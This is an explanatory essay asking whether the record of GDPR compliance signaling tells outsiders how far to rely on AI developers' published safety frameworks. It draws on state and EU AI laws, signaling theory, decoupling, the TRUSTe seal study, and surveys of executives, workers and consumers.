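# Compliance as a reputational signal: what GDPR suggests about AI developers' safety frameworks

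## What GDPR and AI safety frameworks ask of companies

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on how organisations handle information about people. It has applied since May 2018, and companies can cite their compliance as a reason to trust them. AI safety frameworks are newer. In these published documents, AI developers explain how they will assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models.

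Under both GDPR and AI safety frameworks, companies make public promises about work that outsiders mostly cannot see. Customers can read a privacy notice but cannot watch what the company's code collects, and readers of a safety framework cannot watch the tests that come before a model's release. The promise is a signal, a visible statement from which outsiders infer the company's practice, meaning what its staff and systems do. Researchers and regulators have had more than eight years to compare GDPR promises with practice. AI safety frameworks have existed for only about three years, and there is much less evidence about them. If the experience with GDPR carries over to safety frameworks, it could already help outsiders judge how far to rely on them. Whether it carries over depends partly on how similar the two sets of duties are.

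### GDPR's duties and fines

GDPR covers personal data, which means any information relating to an identifiable living person. Most of its duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. Companies based elsewhere have the same duties if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Article 5 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) lists the principles on which the rest of the law builds. A controller must:

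- have a legal ground for using the data, such as consent or a contract, and be fair and open with people about it;
- collect data for stated purposes and not reuse it for incompatible ones;
- collect no more than those purposes need;
- keep the data accurate;
- delete it, or strip out what identifies people, once the purpose no longer needs it;
- protect it against loss, damage and unauthorised use.

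Article 5(2) adds a seventh principle, accountability, which requires the controller to "be able to demonstrate compliance" with the other six. ISW Legal's *Principles relating to processing of personal data* explains that a company has to show its compliance, "not just assert it". In practice, controllers keep records of what they do with data and write an impact assessment before starting anything likely to put people at high risk. But a company owes this demonstration mainly to the regulator. Its customers have no general right to read the records or assessments. They can read the privacy notice and ask for a copy of the data the company holds about them, which shows only a small part of what the company does in practice.

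The privacy notice is the part of GDPR compliance that most people see. Articles 13 and 14 require it to cover who the controller is, why and on what legal basis the controller uses the data, who else receives the data, how long the controller will keep it, and what rights the person has.

The data protection officer (DPO) monitors compliance inside the company. Public bodies must appoint one, and so must companies whose core business involves large-scale monitoring of people or large-scale use of sensitive data such as health records. To protect the DPO's independence, the law bars the employer from instructing the DPO on how to do the job or dismissing the DPO for doing it, and it requires the DPO to report directly to the highest level of management.

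Data protection authorities, the public regulators in each member state, enforce GDPR from outside the company. They can demand information, carry out audits, enter premises, order a company to stop using data, and impose fines. Fines come in two tiers, and failures in record-keeping, security measures or the DPO rules fall in the lower one, with a maximum of €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover. Thomas Helbing's *Principles Relating to Processing (Article 5 GDPR)*, a legal commentary, explains that breaches of the Article 5 principles fall in the upper tier, with a maximum of €20 million or 4% of turnover. The higher figure applies in each tier, so the upper-tier maximum is €20 million for a company with a turnover of €100 million and €400 million for one with a turnover of €10 billion. People whose data a company has mishandled can also complain to an authority or sue for compensation.

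These duties were still in place in late October 2026, although the EU was considering changes to GDPR. The European Commission had proposed amendments in November 2025, in a package called the digital omnibus. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in a press release, *Digital rulebook* (Council of the EU, 2026). The governments rejected the Commission's narrower definition of personal data, according to White's report *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, published the next day. They also backed new provisions on using personal data to train AI and agreed to reduce the number of cases in which websites must ask for consent to cookies. The European Parliament had not yet settled its own position, and negotiations between the institutions could not begin until it did.

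### From voluntary frameworks to legal duties

A safety framework typically names capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, such as being able to give expert-level help with a biological weapon. It also describes how the developer will test for them and which safeguards it will apply if a model reaches one. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs over the following eight months. At an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish a framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. At least twelve developers have now published one.

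None of this was legally required at first. The California Legislature changed that in its state with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, as the National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025) notes. In the bill's findings, legislators acknowledged that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, but judged that not all of them were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

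SB 53's main duties apply to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model provides expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

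The framework must cover ten topics, including the developer's capability thresholds, the safeguards tied to them, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer must describe how it "approaches" each topic, but the statute does not specify where a threshold should sit or how strong a safeguard should be. A developer may also change its framework, including by loosening it, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days of any material change.

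A large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it describes what kind of material it has removed and why. It must send summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, but the public has no right to see them.

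The penalty clause probably matters most to anyone who relies on a framework. A large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The same cap applies if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case.

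Earlier drafts of the bill were tougher. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception, according to a California Legislature analysis of the amendments. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, one version would also have required annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to allow time for the number of AI auditors to grow. The final law does not require these audits.

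This enforcement looks light compared with GDPR's. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, SB 53's $1 million cap is 0.2% of that revenue, while GDPR's 4% would be $20 million. Penalties for several violations could add up, but SB 53's cap does not grow with the company as GDPR's does. The act also contains no inspection power like that of the data protection authorities and creates no protected officer like the DPO. The nearest equivalent is its whistleblower protection, which bars developers from retaliating against employees responsible for managing critical safety risks who, with reasonable cause, report a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the public.

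New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) closely follows California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text (New York State Senate, *Senate Bill 8828*, 2026) repeats California's ten topics and its ban on misleading statements almost word for word, though a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Before the final amendment, these limits were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services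 that can write further rules, a power that may matter more than the fines.

Illinois has gone further in checking compliance. Governor JB Pritzker signed a law on 6 July 2026 that requires large developers to publish and follow a framework from 1 January 2028. From the same date, they must hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act and explains each deviation, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report.

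All three state laws face some federal opposition. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" (quoted in DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025. Providers whose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations (a tenth of California's figure), must assess and mitigate that risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, describes one way to do so. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show the Commission by other means that they meet the Act's requirements. Signatories to the safety and security chapter commit to writing a framework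 that considers four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They send the framework to the Commission's AI Office. The public may get only a summary, and only where publishing it would help to assess or reduce the risk. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine providers of general-purpose models. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which is much closer to GDPR's fines than any penalty in the American laws.

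### Who writes the duties

Legislators wrote GDPR's duties, which bind a company whatever its privacy notice contains. A retailer that keeps customers' data for longer than it needs breaks the law even if it discloses the practice in its notice. Under SB 53, by contrast, a developer writes most of the standard it must meet. A developer that sets a lenient threshold and follows it complies, while one that sets a demanding threshold and falls short can owe a penalty. This seems to give developers a reason to promise less or to make vaguer promises.

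The difference between GDPR and SB 53 is one of degree. GDPR has plenty of open wording that each company has to interpret, such as "appropriate technical or organisational measures", and Helbing observes that the generality of the Article 5 principles raises questions of legal certainty when fines are at stake. Still, an authority or a court ultimately decides what "appropriate" means. Under SB 53, a court could decide whether a developer had kept to its threshold, but the statute provides no standard for deciding whether the threshold was sensible.

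There is a case for leaving the drafting to developers. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) point out that the companies hold much of the relevant expertise, and that a government which legislates too early may entrench rules that do not work. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, similarly supports mandatory transparency as a starting point because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

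Some lawmakers and officials now want the state to set minimum standards. New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 10456* (2026), introduced in May, would have the new state office adopt such standards for frameworks by July 2028. In California, a state report released on 18 November 2026 recommended that the state, rather than companies, set baseline standards for all AI developers, with independent testing throughout a model's development, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Such standards would bring frameworks closer to the GDPR model. Under SB 53 as it stands, the developer chooses the thresholds and safeguards, and the state can penalise it for departing from them.

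## When a claim of compliance tells outsiders something

A published policy helps an outsider only if careful companies are more likely than careless ones to publish it. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out when this happens, using the example of employers and job applicants. An employer can see how much education an applicant has, but not how productive the applicant will be.

In Spence's example, productive workers are worth 2 to the employer and less productive ones are worth 1. Each unit of education takes money, time and effort worth 1 to a less productive worker and 0.5 to a productive one. The example assumes that education doesn't affect productivity. Suppose the employer pays 2 to applicants with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A productive worker who gets 1.5 units ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is better than the 1 they would get without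 it. A less productive worker would end up with only 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so they don't get the education. The employer's guess about who is productive is therefore right, and education works as a signal.

The employer can tell the two groups apart with any requirement between 1 and 2 units, but below 1 everyone studies and above 2 nobody does. So a signal has to be harder for the worse type to send, and the extra difficulty has to be enough to change what that type does.

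Some time after hiring people, Spence's employer also learns how productive they are and adjusts the next round of offers. A company's customers rarely find out what happened to their data, so they could go on misreading a privacy policy for years.

### Adding a fine

The same reasoning applies to a privacy policy. Suppose trust is worth 10 to any firm, and writing a policy costs a careful firm 1 and a careless firm 1.5, perhaps because the careless firm first has to find out what data it holds. The careful firm gains 9 by publishing and the careless firm gains 8.5, so both publish. The careless firm's 50% higher cost makes no difference because the reward is so much larger than either cost.

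If a firm whose practice contradicts its policy is fined 40 when caught, and the probability of being caught is p, publishing costs the careless firm 1.5 + 40p on average. It stops publishing only when that exceeds 10, so p must be above 8.5/40, or about 21%. If exposure also destroys the trust the firm had gained, the threshold falls to 17%. Doubling the fine to 80 lowers the original threshold to about 11%. But a fine of 8 would not deter the careless firm even if detection were certain, because 1.5 + 8 is less than 10.

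Inspectors also have to be reasonably accurate. If they wrongly fined careful firms more than 22.5% of the time, those firms would stop publishing too.

The fine in this example punishes a false claim, whereas most GDPR fines punish the mishandling of data itself. A fine for mishandling data gives a careless firm a reason to become careful, but no reason to withhold its privacy notice, which it must publish anyway. If these fines work, outsiders benefit because more firms are careful, even though the notice is no more useful for identifying which ones. California's penalty for departing from a published safety framework is closer to the fine in the example, except that a large developer cannot avoid it by publishing nothing.

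### What a reader can infer

Bayes' rule gives the reader's side of the example:

P(careful | publishes) = P(publishes | careful) × P(careful) / P(publishes)

Suppose that 30 out of 100 firms are careful and that all 30 publish a policy. If 90% of the 70 careless firms also publish one, that adds 63 publishers, and the chance that any given publisher is careful is 30/93, or 32%. Readers who already knew that 30% of firms are careful learn almost nothing from seeing a policy. If only 20% of the careless firms publish, that adds 14 publishers, and the chance rises to 30/44, or 68%. Publishing is then a useful signal, though nearly a third of publishers are still careless.

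In both cases, outsiders learn more when a firm doesn't publish a policy than when it does. Every careful firm publishes one, so a firm without a policy must be careless. This gives careless firms a strong reason to publish something.

### Cheap talk and legal minimums

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that take no money or effort to make and carry no penalty if false. Cheap talk can still inform people when the speaker and the listener want the same thing, as when two friends agree where to meet. But a careless company wants to hide its carelessness from customers who want to know about it. "We take your privacy seriously" is therefore weak evidence, because any company can write it.

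A company's reputation can sometimes make its claims credible, as signaling costs do in Spence's model. Spence left reputation out because most people look for jobs too rarely to become known for honest reporting. Large companies deal with the public every day and could gain from being known for accuracy. But this works only if outsiders eventually learn which statements were true, so they still need a way to check them.

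A legal minimum also removes the signal, because every company has to meet it. All controllers must publish a privacy notice under GDPR, so having one doesn't distinguish a company from its competitors. Spence showed that a job market can reach a similar state, in which every applicant gets the same education because employers assume the worst of anyone without it, and employers then can't use education to tell applicants apart. The legal duty may still be worth having, since an enforced minimum can improve what all companies do. But a company that wants to stand out has to offer something the law doesn't require, such as the voluntary certification available under GDPR.

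### Decoupling

The firms in these examples calculate whether a misleading policy will benefit them, but sociologists have described how a company's practice can diverge from its policy without anyone planning it. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many of their offices, programmes and procedures because society expects a proper organisation to have them. These bring legitimacy and resources whether or not they help with the work.

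However, the expected structures often fit the work badly. General rules don't suit every case, and rules from different sources conflict. An organisation that enforced all of them strictly would mostly create a public record of its own failures. So managers let daily work diverge from the formal structure, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. They leave the work to professionals, keep goals vague and make inspection ceremonial. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals count the patients they treat and try to ignore information about cure rates. Organisations in the same industry can end up with very similar structures and very different practice, which makes it hard to compare companies by reading their policies.

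Meyer and Rowan argue that decoupled organisations depend on a "logic of confidence" rather than on fraud. Managers, staff and outsiders all assume that everyone else is doing their job. If they are right, a sincere privacy manager could give outsiders a false account of what the company's code does because nobody has checked. Their paper proposes this mechanism on theoretical grounds, with examples mostly from schools and hospitals, and does not estimate how common decoupling is.

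Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish two kinds of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a policy but does not follow it, as when a company promises annual privacy training and never holds it. In means–ends decoupling, the organisation follows the policy, but the policy does little to advance its intended goal. For example, a company might train every employee each year while its apps go on collecting just as much unnecessary data.

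Bromley and Powell consider means–ends decoupling the more common and more consequential of the two. They argue that it makes organisations more complex internally, keeps them in constant reform and often diverts resources from their core goals. It is also harder to catch, because an inspector who asks whether the training took place will find that it did. In the earlier example, p could be high for broken promises and close to zero for useless ones.

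### When courts accept the symbol

The calculation with the fine assumed that an inspector checks what a company does in practice. In *Working Law*, Lauren Edelman (2016), a scholar of law and sociology, argued that courts and regulators often come to look at an organization's policy instead. She was writing about American employment law, where the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination but largely leaves employers to work out how to comply.

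*Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) summarises the process. Because the law is ambiguous, compliance staff decide what it means in practice. They tend to interpret it in terms of managerial aims, such as efficiency and a lower risk of being sued, and set up training, written policies and diversity offices to match. These structures spread from company to company until they look like best practice, and judges and policymakers begin to treat them as evidence that a company has obeyed the law. Edelman called this "legal endogeneity", because the organisations the law is meant to control end up shaping what it means. The result is symbolic compliance, meaning policies, forms and training that look like obedience but change practice little. Substantive compliance would change practice in ways that serve the law's purpose.

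*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the last step on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. It found that judges increasingly inferred that an employer had not discriminated merely because it had structures such as grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies. Judges were most likely to do so when the plaintiffs had little clout, and when the legal theory required judges to rule on something about the organisation that they could not observe.

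That last finding matters most here because data handling inside a company is also hard to observe. If an authority accepts tidy documents as proof of compliance, a careless firm can lower its chance of being caught by producing them, and the threat of a fine deters it much less. However, the study measures what judges wrote rather than how employers treated people, and it covers American courts in a different field of law. Waldman argues, partly from interviews with engineers and privacy professionals, that the same process is under way in privacy law.

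### A test on privacy seals

Long before GDPR applied, American websites could pay for a seal that vouched for their privacy practices. The best-known issuer was TRUSTe. In 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, endorsed such private schemes as an alternative to comprehensive regulation. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) checked whether sites with a seal were safer than sites without one.

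Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a firm whose automated systems tested websites. The systems entered a different email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. They also used isolated virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and scan for spyware. He matched the results to TRUSTe's membership list for about half a million of the most popular sites.

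| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe-certified | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Not certified | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

Edelman used Bayes' rule to show that a certificate is evidence of trustworthiness only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. In this case, about 0.17% of trustworthy sites held the seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. Most certified sites were trustworthy, but a certified site was more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as an uncertified one, so a visitor who saw the seal should have trusted the site slightly less.

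One possible explanation is that certified sites tended to be more complicated and so had more ways to fail an automated test. Edelman therefore repeated the analysis using only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, and controlled for traffic and type of site. The link between the seal and untrustworthiness was still statistically significant.

He attributed the pattern to adverse selection, in which a lax offer attracts the worst candidates. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments of their practices, and several of its rules repeated duties that sites already had under federal law or credit card companies' terms. It charged members up to $7,999 a year, and Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* pointed out that certifiers like it earned nothing from rejecting an applicant. It had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since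 January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. A careless site's chance of losing its seal was probably far below the 21% in the earlier example.

Careless sites could get the seal because it cost little and the checks were weak. They wanted it more than careful sites did, perhaps because an obscure site with something to hide gains much more from a seal than a well-known, careful site that visitors already trust. This cannot be the full explanation, since Microsoft and eBay displayed the seal too.

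A rival seal, BBBOnLine, checked applicants more thoroughly and required membership of a local Better Business Bureau. Only 3 (about 1%) of its 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy, although the difference from uncertified sites was not statistically significant. Strict certification seems to have produced a better group of sites, but the checks were slow, few sites joined, and the programme eventually closed to new applicants.

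TRUSTe's seal may also have become less reliable over time. When Edelman applied then-current safety ratings to old membership lists, none of the 28 members from January 1998 was rated untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 from January 2006. He suggested that users learn slowly, so later, worse members could benefit from the trust that reputable early members had built. This result is weaker than the main comparison because it assumes that sites' behaviour had not changed since they joined.

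TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study when Edelman first circulated it. The company said 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and every successful applicant had to change its policies, practices or website first. It added that SiteAdvisor sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy. It also said that two of four sites Edelman had named had left the programme, and that another had never been certified and was on the list by mistake.

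Some of this reply is persuasive. SiteAdvisor tested for spam and spyware, while TRUSTe certified privacy policies, and a site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman's figures therefore show that the seal was a poor guide to the things he thought users cared about, not that members were breaking TRUSTe's rules. He also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, as he disclosed. And it is possible that TRUSTe made every applicant improve but its members were still worse than other sites. The study cannot rule this out, because it compares sites with each other and not with their own earlier practices.

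The FTC's later case concerned TRUSTe's own conduct. In November 2014 the FTC announced that TRUSTe had agreed to settle charges of deceiving consumers. TRUSTe's website had stated that it recertified members every year, but according to the complaint, it failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe had also let members keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. *Feds say Web privacy firm deceived consumers* (Bailey, 2014) quotes the FTC as saying, "Seals and certifications are persuasive to consumers."

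TRUSTe paid $200,000, which is less than $200 for each missed review. The settlement barred it from misrepresenting its certification process, and the FTC (2015) approved the final order the following March. The case is a clear example of policy–practice decoupling in a company whose whole business was checking others, and the regulator took years to act. It does not show that the sites TRUSTe failed to review were unsafe.

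### Whether symbols can become substance

Symbolic compliance may still improve how a company handles data. A company that appoints a privacy officer for appearances has still hired someone whose career depends on privacy, and it usually has to provide a budget. The officer may draw up the company's first proper list of the data it holds. Engineers may then find it easier to follow the policy than to keep explaining why they haven't. Meyer and Rowan's account allows for something like this, since they thought people who publicly commit to a structure also work to keep things running behind the scenes. GDPR may make this more likely by protecting the data protection officer from dismissal for doing the job.

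But staff and budgets can grow without much effect on practice, which is what Bromley and Powell would expect when the link between means and ends is unclear. Waldman acknowledges that many privacy professionals work hard to protect consumers, but sees them as "pushing against a powerful tide". TRUSTe had staff and a budget throughout the years when, according to the FTC, it was skipping reviews. Its income came from the companies it was supposed to check. Companies also pay their own DPOs, so a lot depends on whether the legal protections give a DPO any real influence over what engineers build.

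## What executives said about GDPR compliance as a sign of trust

Before GDPR took effect, many writers predicted that compliance would help companies' reputations. Three years later, there was still little evidence on whether it had. Buckley, Caulfield and Becker (2021), in *It may be a pain in the backside but*, therefore asked 14 senior executives what GDPR had done for their companies.

The executives worked at six companies in the UK and Ireland: a small technology firm, a publisher, a manufacturer, and a large drinks company, law firm and bank. They included chief executives and heads of legal, marketing, IT and security. The researchers, at University College London, found them through personal networking because senior managers rarely give up time to discuss a commercially sensitive subject. One researcher conducted all the interviews.

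The interviewer first asked each executive about their job and company, then asked open questions about GDPR's effects. Next, the interviewer went through a checklist of possible benefits and another of possible drawbacks. The benefits included a better reputation and higher customer trust, and the interview guide listed "How do you know?" as a follow-up question on trust. Some executives may therefore have discussed reputation only because the interviewer raised it.

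### Mostly a minimum standard

Many of the executives first said that compliance did nothing for their company's reputation. The publisher's chief executive doubted that customers thought about it much, since every company now had to comply. A colleague called compliance "a minimum standard". As they talked, several executives concluded that complying helps a company little but failing to comply can hurt it.

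A few people in marketing and security were more positive. A marketer at the drinks company thought customers wanted brands that "do the right thing". An executive at the bank said compliance reassured customers that they would not receive spam. The bank's security chief thought its certificate for ISO 27001, an international standard for information security, showed customers that the bank took security seriously. But GDPR doesn't require that certificate, and a company has to pass an outside audit to get it, so it is a stronger signal than obeying the law.

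Buckley and colleagues list reputation among GDPR's direct benefits because some companies used compliance to signal that they could be trusted, but they also conclude that the interviews did not support earlier predictions of higher consumer trust or a competitive advantage. None of the answers quoted in the paper's discussion of reputation mentions a customer survey or a change in sales.

### Hygiene factors

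An IT executive at the law firm called compliance "a hygiene factor". The term comes from the psychologist Frederick Herzberg, who argued that some features of a job, such as pay and working conditions, make people unhappy when they are bad but do little to motivate them when they are good. Marketers later used the term for the basic things that customers expect from any business. For example, diners avoid a restaurant if they hear its kitchen is dirty, but few choose one because its kitchen is clean.

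If GDPR compliance works the same way, a company can lose customers through a privacy scandal but gains few by avoiding one. The company still has good reason to look compliant, because keeping customers' trust can be worth as much as winning it. An executive who sees compliance as a minimum may therefore be as keen to display it as one who sees it as a selling point.

The drinks company's lawyer said that customers' expectations had risen more than their trust. For example, a shopper who learns that companies must delete old data may start to think that shops should do so, without becoming more confident that any particular shop does. If expectations rose without trust, a privacy failure would be more damaging, and companies would get little credit for doing what customers already think they should.

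### What the companies changed

The executives had much more to say about changes inside their companies. They all stressed the importance of privacy. The researchers at first found this contrived, but after further questions they decided that the concern was sincere and driven by fear of fines. One executive at a large company said a data leak was the one thing that could "blow our company up". A finance director at a smaller company thought that even a small extra cost could put the company out of business.

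This fear gave legal, compliance and IT departments bigger budgets, more staff and more influence. The drinks company's lawyer used the size of the fines to get colleagues' attention during training, and estimated that data protection had taken about 15% of the previous year's legal budget. An IT director complained that GDPR projects always took priority over other work, such as automation. The drinks company's lawyers stopped the marketing team from reusing data from a campaign to find new customers. If the marketer's account is accurate, the rules changed how the company used people's data, even though the change was commercially unwelcome.

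The effects on IT systems varied:

- Two companies made fundamental changes.
- One adjusted how it classified its data.
- One had started after 2018 and designed its systems with GDPR in mind.
- Two changed nothing in their infrastructure.

Two companies made fundamental changes. The smaller one, which had relied on a vast number of spreadsheets, moved everything to the cloud, went paperless and cut its headcount by two-thirds. The other, a large company, combined its customer databases from different countries at headquarters and asked every customer to opt in again. It also began automatically flagging and deleting potential customers' details after a year without contact. GDPR sped up these changes, but both companies already had reasons to make them. The smaller one needed to get its records in order, and the larger one had already decided to rely more on data in its marketing.

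Executives at the smaller companies first said that GDPR had barely affected their marketing. When the interviewer asked about collecting only necessary data, they realised that they had stopped requesting extra information to use in later campaigns. This is one of the more convincing findings in the study because the executives hadn't thought to claim credit for the change.

The large companies all audited their data, which meant finding out what personal information they held and where. Executives found this tedious but useful, and the drinks company's lawyer showed the results to directors. But when asked about audits, an interviewee at one small company replied, "What's a data audit?" Two other small companies weren't sure whether they had done one and assumed their IT contractor had handled it. One IT provider, however, said clients needed to know for themselves where their personal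 data was.

GDPR has no general requirement for an audit by that name, so a company that doesn't know the term isn't necessarily breaking the law. Still, it is hard to see how a company could be confident in its privacy notice without knowing what data it holds.

### What the interviews cannot show

The study relies on the executives' own accounts. The researchers didn't inspect databases, test websites or compare privacy notices with what the companies' software collected, so they couldn't tell, for example, whether the automatic deletion rule worked.

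The sample is also small and probably unrepresentative. Companies that agree to discuss GDPR with a researcher may be more comfortable with their record than those that refuse. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that companies tend to put forward their GDPR experts for this kind of study. These experts know the most about compliance, but they often work in the legal and IT departments that gained money and influence from the law, so they have a reason to see it as worthwhile.

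The study also doesn't show a gap between what companies signalled and what they did. The drinks company marketer who talked about brands that do the right thing also described real limits on using customer data. The two companies that didn't change their infrastructure might have ignored the law or might have needed few changes. The small companies' uncertainty about audits is a warning sign, but researchers would have to examine those companies' data handling to know whether their privacy notices were wrong.

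### What workers noticed

Ordinary employees have less reason than executives to defend a company's compliance programme. In *GDPR*, Buckley, Caulfield and Becker (2024) surveyed UK workers who had been with the same employer for at least five years, and so since before the law took effect. They gave 273 people a short preliminary survey in 2022, then questioned 102 of them in more depth.

The longer survey asked people to name GDPR's biggest advantage for their company. Only five of the 102 respondents (4.9%) said that it signaled trust to consumers, and seven said that it signaled trust to employees. The most common answer, from 25 people, was that they didn't know. Better security and more careful handling of data came up more often than trust.

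The results looked quite different when the survey suggested possible effects and asked whether people agreed:

| Effect of GDPR on the company | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better trust and confidence in the brand | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| More care when handling personal data | 72% | 21% | 8% |
| More transparency about using customer data | 62% | 24% | 15% |
| Less personal data collected | 27% | 44% | 28% |

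About half agreed that GDPR had improved trust in the brand, but hardly anyone had mentioned this unprompted. The two questions aren't directly comparable, because someone who thinks security is the biggest advantage can also believe that trust has improved. Survey respondents also tend to agree with statements put to them. Buckley and colleagues suggest that many participants had no firm opinion until they were asked. The workers probably saw a better reputation as a plausible side effect that didn't matter much in their company.

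The answers about collecting less data may be more important. Limiting collection is one of GDPR's core principles, and it changes what data a company holds rather than how it talks about that data. According to the paper's text, more people agreed than disagreed that their company now collected less, but its table shows 28 agreeing and 29 disagreeing. A company could become more careful and more open about its use of data while still collecting as much as before. But these workers may not have been well placed to judge, because about half worked in operations, manufacturing or customer service, and only three in legal, risk or compliance.

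### How compliance staff rate their own companies

Compliance staff should have a better view of how compliant their organisation is. Forvis Mazars and McCann FitzGerald's *GDPR and Digital Legislation* (2024) reports a survey of 106 people responsible for compliance and data protection at larger Irish organisations. Only 15% called their organisation "fully compliant", while 58% chose "materially compliant" and 25% "somewhat compliant". Together, the top two answers made up 73%, down from 80% in the January 2021 edition (Mazars and McCann FitzGerald, 2021). With so few respondents, this fall could easily be due to chance.

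The 15% figure doesn't mean that 85% of organisations were seriously breaking the law. Much of GDPR is open to interpretation, so a careful lawyer might avoid the word "fully" where a less careful one would use it. The two sponsors, an advisory firm and a law firm, advise companies on compliance and benefit when it looks unfinished. Even so, an outsider who takes "we comply with GDPR" to mean full compliance is assuming more than most of these respondents would say about their own organisations.

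The survey also asked what mattered most when organisations decided how much data protection risk to accept. Reputational risk came first, at 39%, and fear of fines second, at 17%. In the earlier interviews, executives had put more emphasis on fines, but fines and reputation are hard to separate because a fine also brings bad publicity. Buckley and colleagues cite research that found share prices about 1% lower than expected three days after a GDPR fine. For the companies in that study, the loss in market value was far larger than the fine, though researchers disagree about how long such effects last.

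Concern about reputational risk is consistent with compliance being a hygiene factor, since the concern is about avoiding harm. But the Irish respondents also saw some benefits. About 77% thought compliance would improve relations with employees, customers and other stakeholders in the long term, up from 58% in 2019. And 47% said compliance work had already brought many benefits, up from 34% a year earlier, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Reputation-risk fear propels GDPR compliance bid* (2024). Neither question measured customer trust separately, and the respondents' jobs depended partly on the law being worthwhile.

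Worry about reputation may also affect how companies ask for consent. D'Assergio et al. (2024), in *The Race for Data*, found that firms dependent on personal data used persuasive cues in their consent requests more often than firms concerned about the reputational risk of breaking GDPR. This suggests that the wording of a request can reflect a company's incentives, though it doesn't show how the company handles the data afterwards.

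### Whether consumers became more trusting

The strongest evidence on consumers comes from Germany. The survey archived as *Trust, Privacy & Data Sharing* questioned about 2,000 adults in April 2018, just before GDPR took effect, and similar numbers in July and October. Of these, 1,269 people took part in all three rounds. *Information is Power* (Farrell, 2021), a bachelor's thesis that reanalyses the data, reports that the original research team found no sign that learning about GDPR between the first two rounds had made people more trusting.

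People who follow news about privacy may differ from those who don't, so the third round included an experiment. Half of the participants, chosen at random, read half a page about their GDPR rights. A quarter read a text of similar length about airline passengers' rights, and the rest read nothing. Before and after this step, all participants rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted Google and Facebook not to share their data with third parties.

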